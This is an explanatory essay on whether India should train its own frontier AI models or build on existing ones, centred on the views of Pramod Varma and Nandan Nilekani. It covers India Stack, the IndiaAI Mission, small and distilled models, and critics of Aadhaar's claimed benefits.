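# Pramod Varma on whether India should build frontier AI models or use existing ones

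## Pramod Varma, India Stack and the choice between building and using AI models

Pramod Varma is an Indian computer scientist who was chief architect of Aadhaar, the biometric identity system that covers nearly all of the country's 1.4 billion people. He later designed much of the public software that Indian banks, shops and government departments rely on, including the payment system UPI. In recent years Indian officials, founders and engineers have argued over whether the country should train its own large AI models, up to the most capable in the world, or use existing ones. Varma leans towards using existing models, and his thinking draws heavily on how he built the earlier systems.

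### From product software to Aadhaar

Varma gives the fullest account of his career in *He quit his own company to build Aadhaar, UPI, ONDC for India*, a July 2024 episode of the Prime Venture Partners Podcast. He began at Infosys, the Bangalore software company, and then helped found a product start-up in Boston. Its software had to fit into many customers' systems and survive years of upgrades, so by 1999 his team had built it around roughly a thousand APIs (application programming interfaces), which are defined ways for one program to request a service from another. A larger company bought the start-up in 2005, and Varma stayed on as its chief architect. The Org's *Pramod Varma* lists Sterling Commerce as his employer before Aadhaar.

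In June 2009 Varma read in a newspaper that the prime minister had asked Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, to give every Indian an identity number. He had not been in touch with Nilekani since the mid-1990s, but he found an introduction and joined. The team made some unusual choices early on. It focused on the number rather than the card. It worked outside the home ministry because the purpose was to let people into the formal economy rather than police a border. It also kept the system very small, with four required personal details, two optional ones, the biometrics and two APIs.

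Two more systems launched in 2015, eSign for digital signatures and DigiLocker for official documents, and Varma and his colleagues piloted UPI the same year. He also worked on India's indirect tax system, vaccination software and school-learning platform, according to the Computer History Museum's *Pramod Varma*. For some years he was chief technology officer of the EkStep Foundation, a non-profit that, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Pramod Varma*, creates free digital tools for learners. He is now co-founder and chief architect of Networks for Humanity (NFH), which the Linux Foundation describes as an international network of labs building shared infrastructure for a digital economy driven by AI. Nilekani is one of NFH's patrons, according to Deep Tech Week's *Networks for Humanity*, so the two men are still close, and it is easy to credit one with the other's opinions on AI.

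### How the shared systems work

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems for identity, payments and documents that public bodies and private firms can build on. India Stack is India's set of these systems. In the 2025 slide deck *The Future of DPI*, Varma writes, "If it can't be reused by others, it's not DPI!"

Suppose a woman who sells fruit from a street stall wants a bank account. She opens the bank's app, enters her Aadhaar number and proves it is hers with a fingerprint, a face scan or a one-time code. The app sends these details through an API to the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar. UIDAI checks them against her record and, if she consents, returns her name, address and date of birth. This meets the bank's legal duty to identify its customer. In a later interview with Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing, titled *Pramod Varma...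 on digital architecture and creating hope*, Varma said the check cost about 10 cents, against $25 for the older procedure. At $25, signing up a customer with five or ten dollars to deposit was not worthwhile. By his figures, only 17 percent of Indians had access to a bank account in 2009.

Next she signs the account agreement. The bank's app sends a short digital fingerprint of the document to a licensed signing company. She confirms her identity again through Aadhaar, and the company returns a signature that anyone can verify. If the bank wants another certificate, she can share it from DigiLocker, where the issuing department has placed an authenticated copy.

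Then, to take payments, she puts up a printed QR code. A customer scans it with the payment app of his choice and enters a PIN. The app sends the instruction through a central switch belonging to the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), and his bank debits him and her bank credits her. Nilekani and Tanuj Bhojwani, writing for the IMF (2023), stress that this works between any two banks, instantly and at no cost to the user.

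Private firms can supply every screen she sees. The bank, the signing company and the payment app compete for her business, and each calls the same public services. Varma says people without phones also use these services, making 120 to 150 million UPI transactions a month by fingerprint at terminals that someone else operates. In September 2026 UIDAI released a kit that lets banks and businesses build Aadhaar face checks into their own services, as reported in Business Today's *UIDAI launches new face authentication software development kit to ease Aadhaar access* (2026). But private access has been limited. Varma said in 2024 that the Aadhaar team had throttled its APIs after pushback, including from the Supreme Court, and that more entrepreneurs would otherwise have used them.

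The systems differ widely in reach. UIDAI had generated more than 1.44 billion Aadhaar numbers by March 2026, and DigiLocker had 676 million users, according to *India's Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026), a paper from the government's press office, PIB. By September 2026, Aadhaar was handling about 100 million authentications a day. UPI carried 24.72 billion payments worth ₹31.13 trillion in November 2026, according to NPCI data in *Festive cheer* (2026), from the news agency IANS. UPI accounted for 86.7 percent of all payment transactions by number in the first half of the year, according to central bank figures in IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026).

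Transaction counts can make a system look more widespread than it is. Varma estimated in 2024 that UPI reached "maybe" 400 to 500 million people, or around a third of the population. Reach also doesn't show how well a system works. Banerjee (2026), in *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*, argues that the evidence for Aadhaar's technical claims, and for the welfare savings its supporters credit to it, is weaker than its international reputation suggests. These doubts matter when people cite India Stack as a proven model for AI policy.

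### From platforms to protocols

Varma consistently keeps the public layer thin and leaves the products to others, but his view of how thin that layer can be has changed over fifteen years. Aadhaar was, in his words, "a full platform story", with one agency holding the records and running the software. DigiLocker was part platform and part APIs. eSign was his first attempt at a protocol, a set of published rules for how programs exchange messages. The market then implements those rules. UPI is also a protocol, but it needed the NPCI's switch in the middle because banks have to settle net balances with one another.

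Beckn, an open protocol that dates from 2018, goes furthest. In *Beckn Protocol*, Srinivasan and Bhoi divide a transaction on it into discovery, ordering, fulfilment and what comes after. In ride-hailing, for instance, a passenger's app sends out a request, drivers' apps that follow the same rules return offers, and the two sides exchange further messages to confirm and complete the ride. No company has to own the marketplace. Namma Yatri, a Bangalore network that works this way, launched in November 2022 with the auto-rickshaw drivers' union. It charges drivers a flat fee and no commission. Nilekani and Bhojwani reported close to 90,000 rides a day about a year after the launch.

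Varma gives practical reasons for the shift. Other governments found India's platforms hard to copy, and a central system is a single point of attack. Connecting UPI to Singapore and France took three or four years, and at that pace, he said, "we will be dead and gone" before it reached 190 countries. But the newer approach has achieved less so far. ONDC, the national e-commerce network that uses Beckn, had about 116,000 retail sellers in December 2025, according to PIB, which is small compared with UPI's scale. Varma calls each of these efforts a ten-year game.

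He applies the same habit to AI. One slide in *The Future of DPI* lists what DPI thinking would mean for AI: democratised compute, open data repositories, open-source models, and smaller language models that start from a use case. These are all for others to build on, and the list does not include a national frontier model.

### Kinds of model and the ladder of options

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. A large language model (LLM) is the kind that handles text. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models at a given time, so it can lose that status within months as more capable models come out.

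A closed model runs on its owner's machines, and everyone else uses it through the owner's service, usually an API. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters so that others can download, run and adapt it, though the training data may well stay private. A narrow model, in Varma's usage, is a smaller or fine-tuned model for one field or task, such as processing insurance papers. These labels overlap, since a company can fine-tune an open-weight foundation model into a narrow one.

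India's options differ in how much control they give, and those that give more control also require more money and skill. For example, a firm might want an assistant that helps farmers with crop-insurance claims in spoken Marathi.

The cheapest way to start is to call a foreign closed model. The firm sends each question to the owner's servers, receives a reply and pays by usage. It needs no specialised chips and can begin within a day, but the owner sets the price and decides which version is offered and who gets access.

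At the next level, the firm downloads an open-weight model and runs it on chips it owns or rents. The farmers' records stay on machines the firm controls, and it can keep the same version of the model for as long as it likes. It now pays for hardware and for engineers to keep the system running.

If the model handles Marathi or insurance terms badly, the firm can fine-tune it. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's existing parameters by training it further on selected data, such as past claims and recorded calls. Most of what the model can do still comes from the original developer's training.

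Training a modest model from scratch is a bigger step, because the developer chooses the data and architecture and starts with untrained parameters. Such models vary widely in size. Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026) reports that Manabendra Saharia of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi worked with the chip company Nvidia on a 300-million-parameter prototype for satellite and mapping data, which his lab is now trying to scale to 3 billion. The start-up Sarvam AI has trained language models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Saharia rejects the idea that India must either compete at the frontier or only fine-tune other people's models, calling it "a false choice".

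The most demanding option is to compete at the frontier, which means matching the leading laboratories in computing power, data and research staff, and doing so again each time they release a better model. Countries might share the cost. BharatGen, a government-funded model-building project that began at IIT Bombay, has joined Project Tapestry, in which seven countries plan to build frontier models together and let each partner train its own version.

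The line between "using" and "building" on this ladder is unclear, and fine-tuning is arguably both. Someone who says that India should not build LLMs may mean only the top rung, while a listener thinks they also object to Saharia's mapping model. A sovereign model is one that a country trains and controls at home, but speakers also disagree about how much of the chain has to be domestic. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who directs BharatGen, told Shaastra that India must control the data, the architecture, the training process and the values that developers instil after the main training, but he did not mention chips. Varma expects firms to work on several rungs at once, with narrow models doing the routine work and calling on a large general one when needed.

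### What the IndiaAI Mission funds

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's main AI programme, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about ₹104 billion). It funds nearly every stage of building and using AI through seven pillars, which cover computing power, model development, datasets, applications, skills, finance for start-ups, and safety.

The mission provides computing through GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, but does not own most of them. Private companies bid to supply them and the government subsidises the users, which somewhat resembles India Stack. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports 14 winning bidders. The shared pool passed 34,000 GPUs in May 2025, according to PIB's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), and stood at 38,231 in March 2026, when start-ups and academics paid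 around ₹65 per GPU per hour. By then the mission had approved 190 projects, including 78 from government bodies and 46 from start-ups and small firms, as Lokmat Times (2026) reported. By July the number of projects had reached 237.

The government has selected 20 model proposals, 12 for large models and 8 for small language models, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). They include two models from Sarvam, a speech-to-speech model from Gnani.AI and multilingual models from BharatGen. The most recent release, of the Chariot-1 models on 26 November, is covered in IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) also lists 62 application prototypes and 20 solutions in use.

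The subsidy favours builders. The government pays the whole computing bill for training a foundation model, but only 40 percent for running models and for applications in particular industries, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. On those terms, the firm with the Marathi assistant would pay nothing for computing if it trained its own foundation model, and 60 percent of the bill if it ran somebody else's.

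## What Varma has said about using AI and about narrow models

Varma has mostly encouraged Indian firms to use existing models, which this subsidy rewards less. His statements on the subject come mainly from two interviews in mid-2024 and a short keynote in February 2026, and they are not a worked-out policy. In one of the interviews he said he would not claim to be an AI expert, although he studied AI for his master's degree in the late 1980s.

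### The mothership and the narrow models

On the Prime Venture Partners Podcast in July 2024, host Sanjay Swamy, a venture investor who had worked with Varma on Aadhaar, asked whether global LLMs would be enough for India. Varma predicted a "dual strategy". A few companies would run giant general models that take any question, as a search engine does. These companies have the capital, the experts, thousands of GPUs and data from the web or their own social networks, and he expected them to keep competing at that scale. Other firms could build narrow models and occasionally call a general model, which he called the mothership, through its API. He described this reliance as "no big deal".

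Varma said that narrow models could work out cheaper and better, but he gave no figures. Suppose a health insurer receives thousands of claims a day. A narrow model reads each form, extracts the diagnosis and the amount, and compares them with the policy. When a doctor's letter is unusual, the system sends that claim to a large model. In this invented example, the large model costs one rupee per claim and the narrow one costs 10 paise. If the narrow model passes on one claim in ten, the average cost is 20 paise, 80 percent less than using the large model for every claim. If it passes on half, the average rises to 60 paise, and the insurer still has to pay engineers to maintain the narrow model. The system also has to detect which claims are too hard for the narrow model, or the mistakes will go unnoticed.

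Varma advised people who sell software to businesses to sell the result, such as faster claims, rather than the AI. He said anyone who wanted to build another OpenAI would need "a different play", but did not elaborate.

He said more about Indian model builders in AIM's *India's UPI Moment in AI Will Be Driven by Usage, Not Production*, an undated interview that appears to come from the same summer. Varma expected India's "UPI moment" in AI, when the technology spreads through the population as UPI did, to come through "the usage of AI, more than the production of AI". He was unsure whether another OpenAI would emerge from India, but he wished success to Krutrim, Sarvam and SML, all of which were building foundation models. Visits to Krutrim's chatbot had fallen from 498,700 in April 2024 to 309,200 in June. Varma thought it unfair to say that such efforts weren't working, because a new business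 takes time.

In the article's strongest line against building, the reporter paraphrases Varma as saying that India would reach its goals sooner by applying existing models than by making something like GPT-4 from scratch. Varma's own words were more even-handed. He called it "the wrong dream to believe we only need one API", and said India would need both "mega models" and specialised "micro models". One of his examples was a model that knows Indian law and can draft contracts in Indian languages. An Indian firm would most likely build that model, so his preference for using existing models leaves plenty of room for India to build smaller ones.

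The forecast about narrow models has held up fairly well. Shaastra's *Why AI is thinking small* (2026) reports that smaller, specialised models are gaining ground as large ones become more expensive to run. India's IT minister takes much the same view in *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology*, saying that smaller, focused models can handle more than 90 percent of use cases. Vaishnaw is promoting a programme that pays for such models, so I would treat his figure as a statement of policy more than a measurement. He also wants the small models to be sovereign, a condition Varma did not attach.

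However, general models have improved a great deal since 2024, when Varma was comparing narrow models with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Narrow models are now harder to justify on accuracy alone, so the reason to use one may have to be its price, speed or access to data that a firm won't send abroad.

### Small loans and long forms

Most of Varma's interest in AI comes from a problem his earlier systems left unsolved. By his 2024 estimates, systems for more complicated transactions reached fewer people. eSign and DigiLocker each reached between 100 and 200 million people, far fewer than Aadhaar or UPI, and digital health services reached fewer than 100 million. He thought entrepreneurs who kept programming "the old way" would struggle to get past the first 200 million customers.

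Varma gave the example of a small shopkeeper who needs to borrow 10,000 rupees for two weeks. He didn't give an interest rate, but at an illustrative 24 percent a year, the lender would earn about 92 rupees. Swamy recalled that an identity check used to cost around 1,500 rupees, so a mutual fund wanted customers with at least 300,000 rupees to invest. A bank that paid that much to check the shopkeeper would lose about 1,400 rupees on the loan, before other costs. Varma put the cost of a digital check at 5 rupees, which would leave the bank about 87 rupees to cover its other costs.

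A higher interest rate would not have made the old arrangement work. In an episode of Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing that probably dates from 2025, Varma said local moneylenders charge 80, 100 and sometimes 200 percent. Even at 200 percent a year, two weeks' interest on 10,000 rupees is 767 rupees, about half the cost of the old check. A bank could recover that cost if the shopkeeper kept borrowing, since it has to identify her only once and 26 two-week loans in a row would earn about 2,400 rupees at 24 percent a year. But it can't know in advance that she will return.

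The 87 rupees still have to cover the bank's cost of money, paperwork, collection and bad debts. If one borrower in a hundred repaid nothing, the average loss would be 100 rupees per loan, more than all the interest. So the cheap check makes the loan possible but doesn't by itself make it profitable. Varma wants AI to reduce the remaining processing costs by improving document handling and workflows. He makes the same argument about insurance, where the cost of handling claims rules out a one-rupee policy. Cheap lending also has risks, and he acknowledged in the later podcast that a central banker would worry about people taking on debts they can't repay.

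He also hopes AI will replace forms. Well-off Indians can ask a bank's relationship manager to fill in a 16-page document, he said, but most people have nobody to ask and don't know what the fields mean. He would like a customer to be able to say she wants to pay her electricity bill. The software would identify her and the bill, and she would enter her PIN. He told AIM that with voice payments UPI would "go through the roof", and he expects voice to bring as many as 500 million more people into the digital economy.

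Varma estimates that about half a billion Indians have smartphones, another half a billion have basic phones and 300 million have no phone. Many of the next 500 million therefore probably own a basic phone, which they can talk on but can't easily use to fill in forms. Voice alone does little for the 300 million with no phone, who would still need a terminal and somebody to operate it. A PIN protects the customer from strangers, but she may still approve the wrong payment if the software mishears an amount.

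A voice service also needs models that understand how Indians speak. AIM reported that Sarvam was working on a voice-based model for Indian languages, and that a research centre at the Indian Institute of Science was about to release 16,000 hours of spontaneous speech recorded in 80 districts. Varma's favourite use of AI therefore depends on Indians building some of what it needs, at least speech data and speech models.

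### Programmable systems and signed data

By the time of the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026, much of the Indian debate was about sovereign models. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Dr. Pramod Varma* (2026), Varma mentions "our own LLM" as one argument people could make for India's advantage. He then says that "LLM is only one part of it" and spends the rest of the speech on something else. An automatic summary on the same page lists the pursuit of a sovereign LLM as one of his own two arguments, but in the transcript he neither supports nor opposes the idea.

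Varma argues that India already has two things AI needs. Its public systems are programmable through APIs, and they produce large amounts of data that machines can read and verify. For example, India's goods and services tax (GST) has produced billions of digitally signed invoices, and its electronic road tolls leave proof that a vehicle made a journey.

Together, these could help with the shopkeeper's loan. She might share six months of invoices with a lender, whose model would check the signatures, estimate her income and propose an amount. She would then sign electronically, receive the money over UPI and repay it through a standing instruction. An LLM might handle the conversation, but the lender's confidence would come mostly from the records.

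A digitally signed invoice is "verifiable" only in the sense that one can check who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature can't show that any goods changed hands, so every invoice in a sham trade can still carry a valid signature. Varma told AIM that the tax system already uses AI extensively to detect "circular loops", in which companies invoice one another in a ring to make such trade look real.

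### The "10x or 50x" forecast

Varma ended this part of the keynote with what he called a bold prediction that, ten years from now, countries that have put AI on top of DPI "would have done 10x or 50x better" than countries with no such infrastructure. He was talking about economic progress and growth but didn't name a measure, and what the prediction means depends a good deal on which measure is used.

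If a country without DPI grows by 3 percent a year, its economy will be about 34 percent larger after ten years. Growing ten times as much over the same period, or 344 percent, would take about 16 percent a year. Growing fifty times as much would take about 34 percent a year. Other readings would require even faster growth.

| Meaning of "better" | Yearly growth needed for 10x | Yearly growth needed for 50x |
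|---|---|---|
| Total growth over the decade is 10 or 50 times as large | 16% | 34% |
| The economy ends up 10 or 50 times as large, from an equal start | 30% | 52% |
| The yearly growth rate is 10 or 50 times as high | 30% | 150% |

China grew by about 10 percent a year in its fastest decades, so even the mildest reading of Varma's forecast would mean extraordinary growth. AI may well speed up growth everywhere, but that does little to support the forecast, because countries without DPI can use AI too. The forecast depends on a gap this large between countries with and without DPI, and Varma's speech gives no reason to expect one.

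The forecast is easier to believe if he meant something narrower than national income. The cost of an identity check fell from 1,500 rupees to 5, a factor of 300. He also said in the keynote that India had gone from 1,000 start-ups in 2016 to 100,000, and might have a million by 2035. Costs and counts can change by such factors in a decade, but national income almost never does.

### The dispute over Aadhaar's benefits

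The forecast also assumes that DPI has already done much measurable good, but researchers disagree about how much. The Indian government says Aadhaar-linked welfare payments have saved hundreds of billions of rupees. Banerjee cites the economist Reetika Khera, who traced one widely quoted figure to its source and found that it was the total paid through direct transfers, mistaken for the amount of fraud prevented. Other economists argue that many of the people removed from welfare rolls were eligible, but their fingerprints had failed to scan or they had not got through re-verification.

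The best trial of biometric welfare payments covered about 19 million people in 157 sub-districts of Andhra Pradesh. It found that biometric smartcards reduced delays and leakage, but that programme began three years before Aadhaar existed and used a separate database. A study of Aadhaar's own fingerprint checks, in Jharkhand's food-subsidy scheme, found that corruption fell but between 1.5 and 2 million people lost access to their rations at some point during the rollout. Economists who disputed the study's more favourable reading of the data described the reform as "pain without gain".

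Aadhaar's accuracy raises a similar problem. India's national auditor reported in 2022 that the 99.9 percent figure for detecting duplicate enrolments came from UIDAI itself, and that the process could still issue more than one number to the same person. According to Banerjee, no outside body has had the access needed to test the live database. UIDAI began rolling out a new AI-based matching system in 2026 to improve speed and accuracy.

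Aadhaar's defenders have a response to the criticism that it excludes people. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme in 2018 by four votes to one, largely because it accepted that Aadhaar prevents duplicates, even if it also shuts out some genuine beneficiaries. Varma points out that people without phones can carry a printed code and use the assisted terminals. Those options help someone without a phone more than someone whose fingerprint the scanner rejects, and they don't address Khera's objection about the savings.

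I think these criticisms mostly don't affect the loan argument, since they concern welfare and duplicate identities rather than the price of a bank's identity check. They do more to weaken the claim that India's data trail is ready for AI. Banerjee points out that a ration dealer can scan a woman's fingerprint correctly and then give her less grain than the record shows. An AI system trained on those records would treat her as having received the full amount.

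### The risks he names

Swamy said one of the larger companies in his portfolio expected to cut its workforce by 50 to 60 percent. Varma agreed that AI would be "very harsh" in a few sectors, mostly white-collar ones, and said he wasn't sure what to tell students who asked whether to take a computer science degree. He remained optimistic because most Indians work on farms, in services or in manual jobs, where he expected AI to raise productivity. He also hoped fewer office jobs would lead to more small businesses. He did not discuss what would happen to the drivers and shopkeepers who depend on office workers' spending.

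He also worries about attacks on centralised systems, which can fail all at once, as an electricity grid can. One response is Open Cloud Compute, a project to link many small Indian computing providers into one network. In BloombergQuint's *Nilekani-Backed Open Cloud Compute Could Challenge Big Tech's Data Centre Raj*, Varma says the number of providers it could unite is "potentially in the hundreds". Such a network could suit firms that want to run or fine-tune modest models, but it is a poor fit for frontier training, which needs thousands of closely connected chips. The mothership is also centralised, so a thousand narrow models that call its API would all be affected if it failed. Varma didn't address this problem in the 2024 interview.

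Varma thinks people should own and control the records they generate. From the start of Aadhaar, he expected questions about surveillance and the sale of data, and he thought a democracy ought to ask them. In the keynote he credited India's data protection law with giving people the right to control their data. Banerjee is less confident about Aadhaar's design. Using one permanent number for banking, telecoms, tax and welfare makes it easier to link a person's records, and Aadhaar's customer checks don't clearly separate proving identity from consenting to a particular transaction.

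### Open and closed models

Varma doesn't say in any of these interviews and talks that India should prefer open-weight models or avoid closed ones. In 2024 he was content for firms to call the big companies' models through an API. His interest in fine-tuning doesn't show that he prefers open-weight models, because some companies let customers fine-tune closed models on the company's servers.

Varma comes closest to endorsing open models in his 2025 slide deck, which lists open-source models as part of DPI thinking for AI. He has long worked on open-source software and was a keynote speaker at the Linux Foundation's Open Source Summit India in August 2025, but his support for open software doesn't establish that he has a view on whether model developers should publish their weights. The billing for his talk at the Synapse conference in February 2025 included the need for sovereign AIs, but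 the summary in Synapse's *How India is betting big on AI to reinvent its economy* (2025) covers voice, languages and basic services and doesn't mention sovereign AIs.

He was more revealing on Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing, when the host asked about safeguards for the AI era. Varma wanted communities to have reasonable control over their own future, a fairer spread of knowledge and wealth, and hundreds of competing companies instead of "one company, one choice for the world". Open-weight models would fit those aims, but so would several rival closed ones. When the host asked whether this set him against the companies that already had so much power, Varma said he thought OpenAI and the others would eventually have to care about what their customers wanted, because they needed the revenue. That pressure works only if customers can switch to something comparable. It also would not protect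 them from a government that orders the company to cut them off. Shaastra reported that the United States did this in June 2026, when it told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

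## Nandan Nilekani's position and the critics who answered him

Nandan Nilekani, who ran Aadhaar while Varma designed it, thinks customers will always be able to switch. He is also much blunter than Varma about what India should leave to other countries.

### From the "arms race" to the application layer

In May 2024 Nilekani told a Bengaluru audience, "We are not in the arms race to build the next LLM." Inc42's *India Needs To Prioritise Citizen-First AI Models, Says Nandan Nilekani* also reports him saying that people with capital could do that while India put the technology in people's hands. The EkStep Foundation and its AI group, People+ai, which had just announced 24 partners for Open Cloud Compute, hosted the event.

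He went further that October at an event held by Meta. India's goal "should not be to build one more LLM", he said, because "the big boys" in Silicon Valley could spend the billions. Indians would use those models to produce synthetic data and then train small models quickly. Infinity Compliance's *‘Let the big boys in the Valley do it’* also reports that he praised Meta for releasing its Llama models openly, which he called a "game changer for us in India". The following month he said four or five companies would spend $200 billion on the next LLM, as TelecomTalk reported.

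Manish Gupta, the head of Google's research in India, replied that Nilekani was "not preaching what he practised". Gupta said that with Aadhaar, Nilekani had started with foundations, not use cases. Nilekani answered in December that if India had $50 billion to spend, it should buy computing power and build an AI cloud, according to Business Today's *'If India has $50 billion to spend...'* (2024).

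Gupta is right that Aadhaar came before most of its uses. But no foreign company could have supplied an identity register of Indians, while an Indian firm can download an existing language model. Nilekani attributes Aadhaar's fast growth to need, because the lack of an ID was "a bottleneck" in people's lives. The comparison therefore holds best for languages that foreign models handle badly, where the lack of a good model is also a bottleneck.

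In March 2026, at the Raisina Dialogue, a foreign policy conference in Delhi, Nilekani predicted that AI technology would become a commodity. He counted at least five companies building frontier models in the United States and five in China, and said the lead changed every few months. Buyers could therefore switch from one supplier or country to another. In time, he said, people would care as little about who made a model as they do about who generates their electricity. The transcript, *AI, India & the Speed of Light* (2026), also contains his best evidence for concentrating on applications. His teams took nine months to build a farming assistant for the state of Maharashtra, three months to build one for Ethiopia, and three weeks to build one for Amul, a dairy cooperative with 2.6 million farmers. He didn't say how many farmers use these assistants, how much the farmers gain, or which models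 the assistants use.

In August 2026 he applied the theory to the whole Western approach of larger models, more chips and more data centres. He said that "infrastructure eventually gets commoditised" and that the value then moves to applications (IANS, *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution*, 2026). In October he was still saying that nobody could bottle the technology (IANS, *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered*, 2026).

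This is in tension with his answer to Gupta. If chips and data centres will become commodities, it isn't obvious why India should put $50 billion into them. One possible answer is that a country may want its own supply of something essential even if it is cheap, and that computing power can run anybody's model. But people who want an Indian foundation model can make much the same argument for models.

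### How a large model trains a small one

Nilekani's October 2024 plan uses the large model as a teacher, so a firm needs it during training but not each time a customer asks a question. The firm with the Marathi crop-insurance assistant might collect a few hundred real questions from farmers and have a large model generate the synthetic data, which would be thousands of variations on those questions, each with an answer. People who know the insurance rules check a sample and throw out answers that are wrong or sound unnatural. The firm then fine-tunes a small open-weight model on the rest until it gives similar answers, and runs it on its own machines.

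A related method, knowledge distillation, copies the teacher more closely. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word. After "the hail destroyed her", a teacher might give "crop" 70 percent, "harvest" 20 percent and "roof" 10 percent. Ordinary training text contains only the word that came next, but the teacher's percentages also indicate that "harvest" would have been a reasonable choice. The firm trains the small model to match all these percentages. It can read them directly from an open-weight teacher, while closed models usually return little more than the finished text.

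Nvidia similarly derived a 4-billion-parameter Hindi model from its own 15-billion-parameter multilingual one, and the Indian company Tech Mahindra used the smaller model to develop Indus 2.0, according to Krishnanand (2024) in *Yearender 2024*.

A small model keeps working if its owner loses access to the teacher model. But it tends to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, and a teacher that is weak in Marathi will produce poor Marathi training examples. If the insurance scheme changes, the firm must generate new examples with the teacher or pay people to write them. It may also need permission to use the teacher, since owners of closed models commonly forbid customers to train competing models on their output. Nilekani said at Raisina that "you can't stop" distillation, but he was talking about Chinese companies copying American models, and an Indian bank could hardly plan on breaking its supplier's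 terms. An open-weight teacher with a permissive licence avoids that problem, as long as developers keep publishing good ones.

### Where Nilekani and Varma differ

Both men expect a handful of rich companies to build the largest models. Varma was content for Indian firms to use these models when needed, and Nilekani cares little which one they use because he thinks they can always switch. Varma also explains why a firm would want a small model, mainly to save money, and Nilekani explains how to make one quickly.

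Nilekani and Varma emphasise different data. Nilekani talks mostly about data for training models, such as an open collection of speech in 22 Indian languages that he says Meta and Sarvam both use. Varma's 2026 keynote was about records that a model would use while carrying out a task, such as signed invoices. Their positions on voice are nearly the same. Nilekani's favourite example is a chatbot, built in three weeks, for farmers who speak Bhili, a tribal language.

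Varma and Nilekani differ most over Indian companies that train large models. Varma wished them well, whereas Nilekani advised start-ups to stay out of that business, NDTV reported. Varma was mostly predicting where the value would arise, and a founder can accept that prediction and still think there is room for one more company. When Nilekani brought up Sarvam's new model at Raisina, he said the company had built what somebody else built the year before. Sarvam's work shows that Indians can train such models, but Nilekani used it to argue that owning one gives nobody much control.

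Their agreement on the rest shouldn't count as two independent opinions. After Aadhaar they both worked with EkStep, which Nilekani backs, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Open Networks, DPIs Are Key to Scaling Social Impact* names Nilekani as a co-founder of Networks for Humanity, where Varma now works. They also share a forecast that India could have a million start-ups by 2035. Nilekani bases it on growth of 20 percent a year from about 150,000, which would produce only around 770,000.

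Nilekani also has a commercial interest in applications. He chairs Infosys, which makes money by adapting technology to clients' businesses. The company estimates that the market for AI services could be worth $300–400 billion by 2030.

### What the frontier costs

Much of the case for leaving frontier models to others is about money. *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get*, a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, compares the IndiaAI Mission's budget of about $1.2 billion over five years with the $91 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent on capital investment in 2025. The mission's budget averages about $240 million a year, slightly less than Alphabet spent on an average day.

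The comparison isn't quite fair, because Alphabet's data centres also run its search engine, YouTube and a cloud business. But if only a tenth of that year's spending had gone into training models, it would still be $9.1 billion, more than seven times the mission's five-year budget.

Nilekani wouldn't put even a hypothetical $50 billion, about 40 times the mission's budget, into foundation models, so his objection is about the best use of money as well as the amount. Palit and Kaur (2026) describe the same trade-off in *India's Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions*. Public money spent on an LLM could instead improve public services, and the returns on the model are uncertain. They also point out that India spends 0.6 percent of GDP on research, compared with 2.4 percent in China. A larger budget could buy chips within a year or two, but training researchers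 would take much longer.

### The reply in Outlook Business

Naveen Ashish, guest faculty in computer science at Berkeley, and Jaijit Bhattacharya, president of the Centre for Digital Economy Policy Research, answered Nilekani in *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models*, a column in Outlook Business. The column is undated, but they probably wrote it shortly before January 2025, because it seems to respond to his remarks of late 2024 and doesn't mention DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model became central to this debate that month.

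They argue that building a useful model no longer requires anything like frontier spending. One of their examples is sparse attention, in which a model compares each word in a passage with only the most relevant others, rather than with every other word as a standard language model does. For a 10,000-word document, comparing each word with only 1,000 others cuts the number of comparisons from about 100 million to 10 million. They also cite better methods for adjusting parameters during training, and pruning, which removes parts of a model that contribute little. They say a smaller model trained on clean Tamil or Assamese text can outperform a much larger general one.

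These savings are real, but the column doesn't give the full cost of training any model. Cheaper training makes a given level of performance easier to reach, but it won't necessarily help India catch up with the best models, because the large laboratories can use the same techniques.

The column gives no price, but AIM reports that Project Indus, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT that former Tech Mahindra chief CP Gurnani unveiled in 2024, cost less than $5 million. A twentieth of the IndiaAI Mission's budget would pay for a dozen projects of that size. But Tech Mahindra used Nvidia's small Hindi model for Indus 2.0, so even a company that had built cheaply later found someone else's model useful.

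Ashish and Bhattacharya also care about what people learn by building models. They want technology companies to fund university laboratories and lend them computing power, so that research flows into Indian products as it does around Stanford and MIT. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, likewise told Nilekani that India risked missing out if it avoided training models. The learning is perhaps the best argument for building a model that is not the cheapest or most capable available, because engineers who have trained one should be better at fine-tuning and judging others. But this depends on those engineers staying in India, and Palit and Kaur note that much of the country's best technical talent already leaves for the United States and Europe.

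### Two meanings of "building an LLM"

The two sides are often talking about different projects. When Nilekani says India shouldn't build an LLM, he means entering a contest that costs billions of dollars. Ashish and Bhattacharya write that India "does not need to compete with tech giants on size", which concedes most of his point. Several of the methods they recommend, including distillation, pruning and fine-tuning, also require an existing model. Nilekani recommended much the same approach in October 2024, when he called it building small models.

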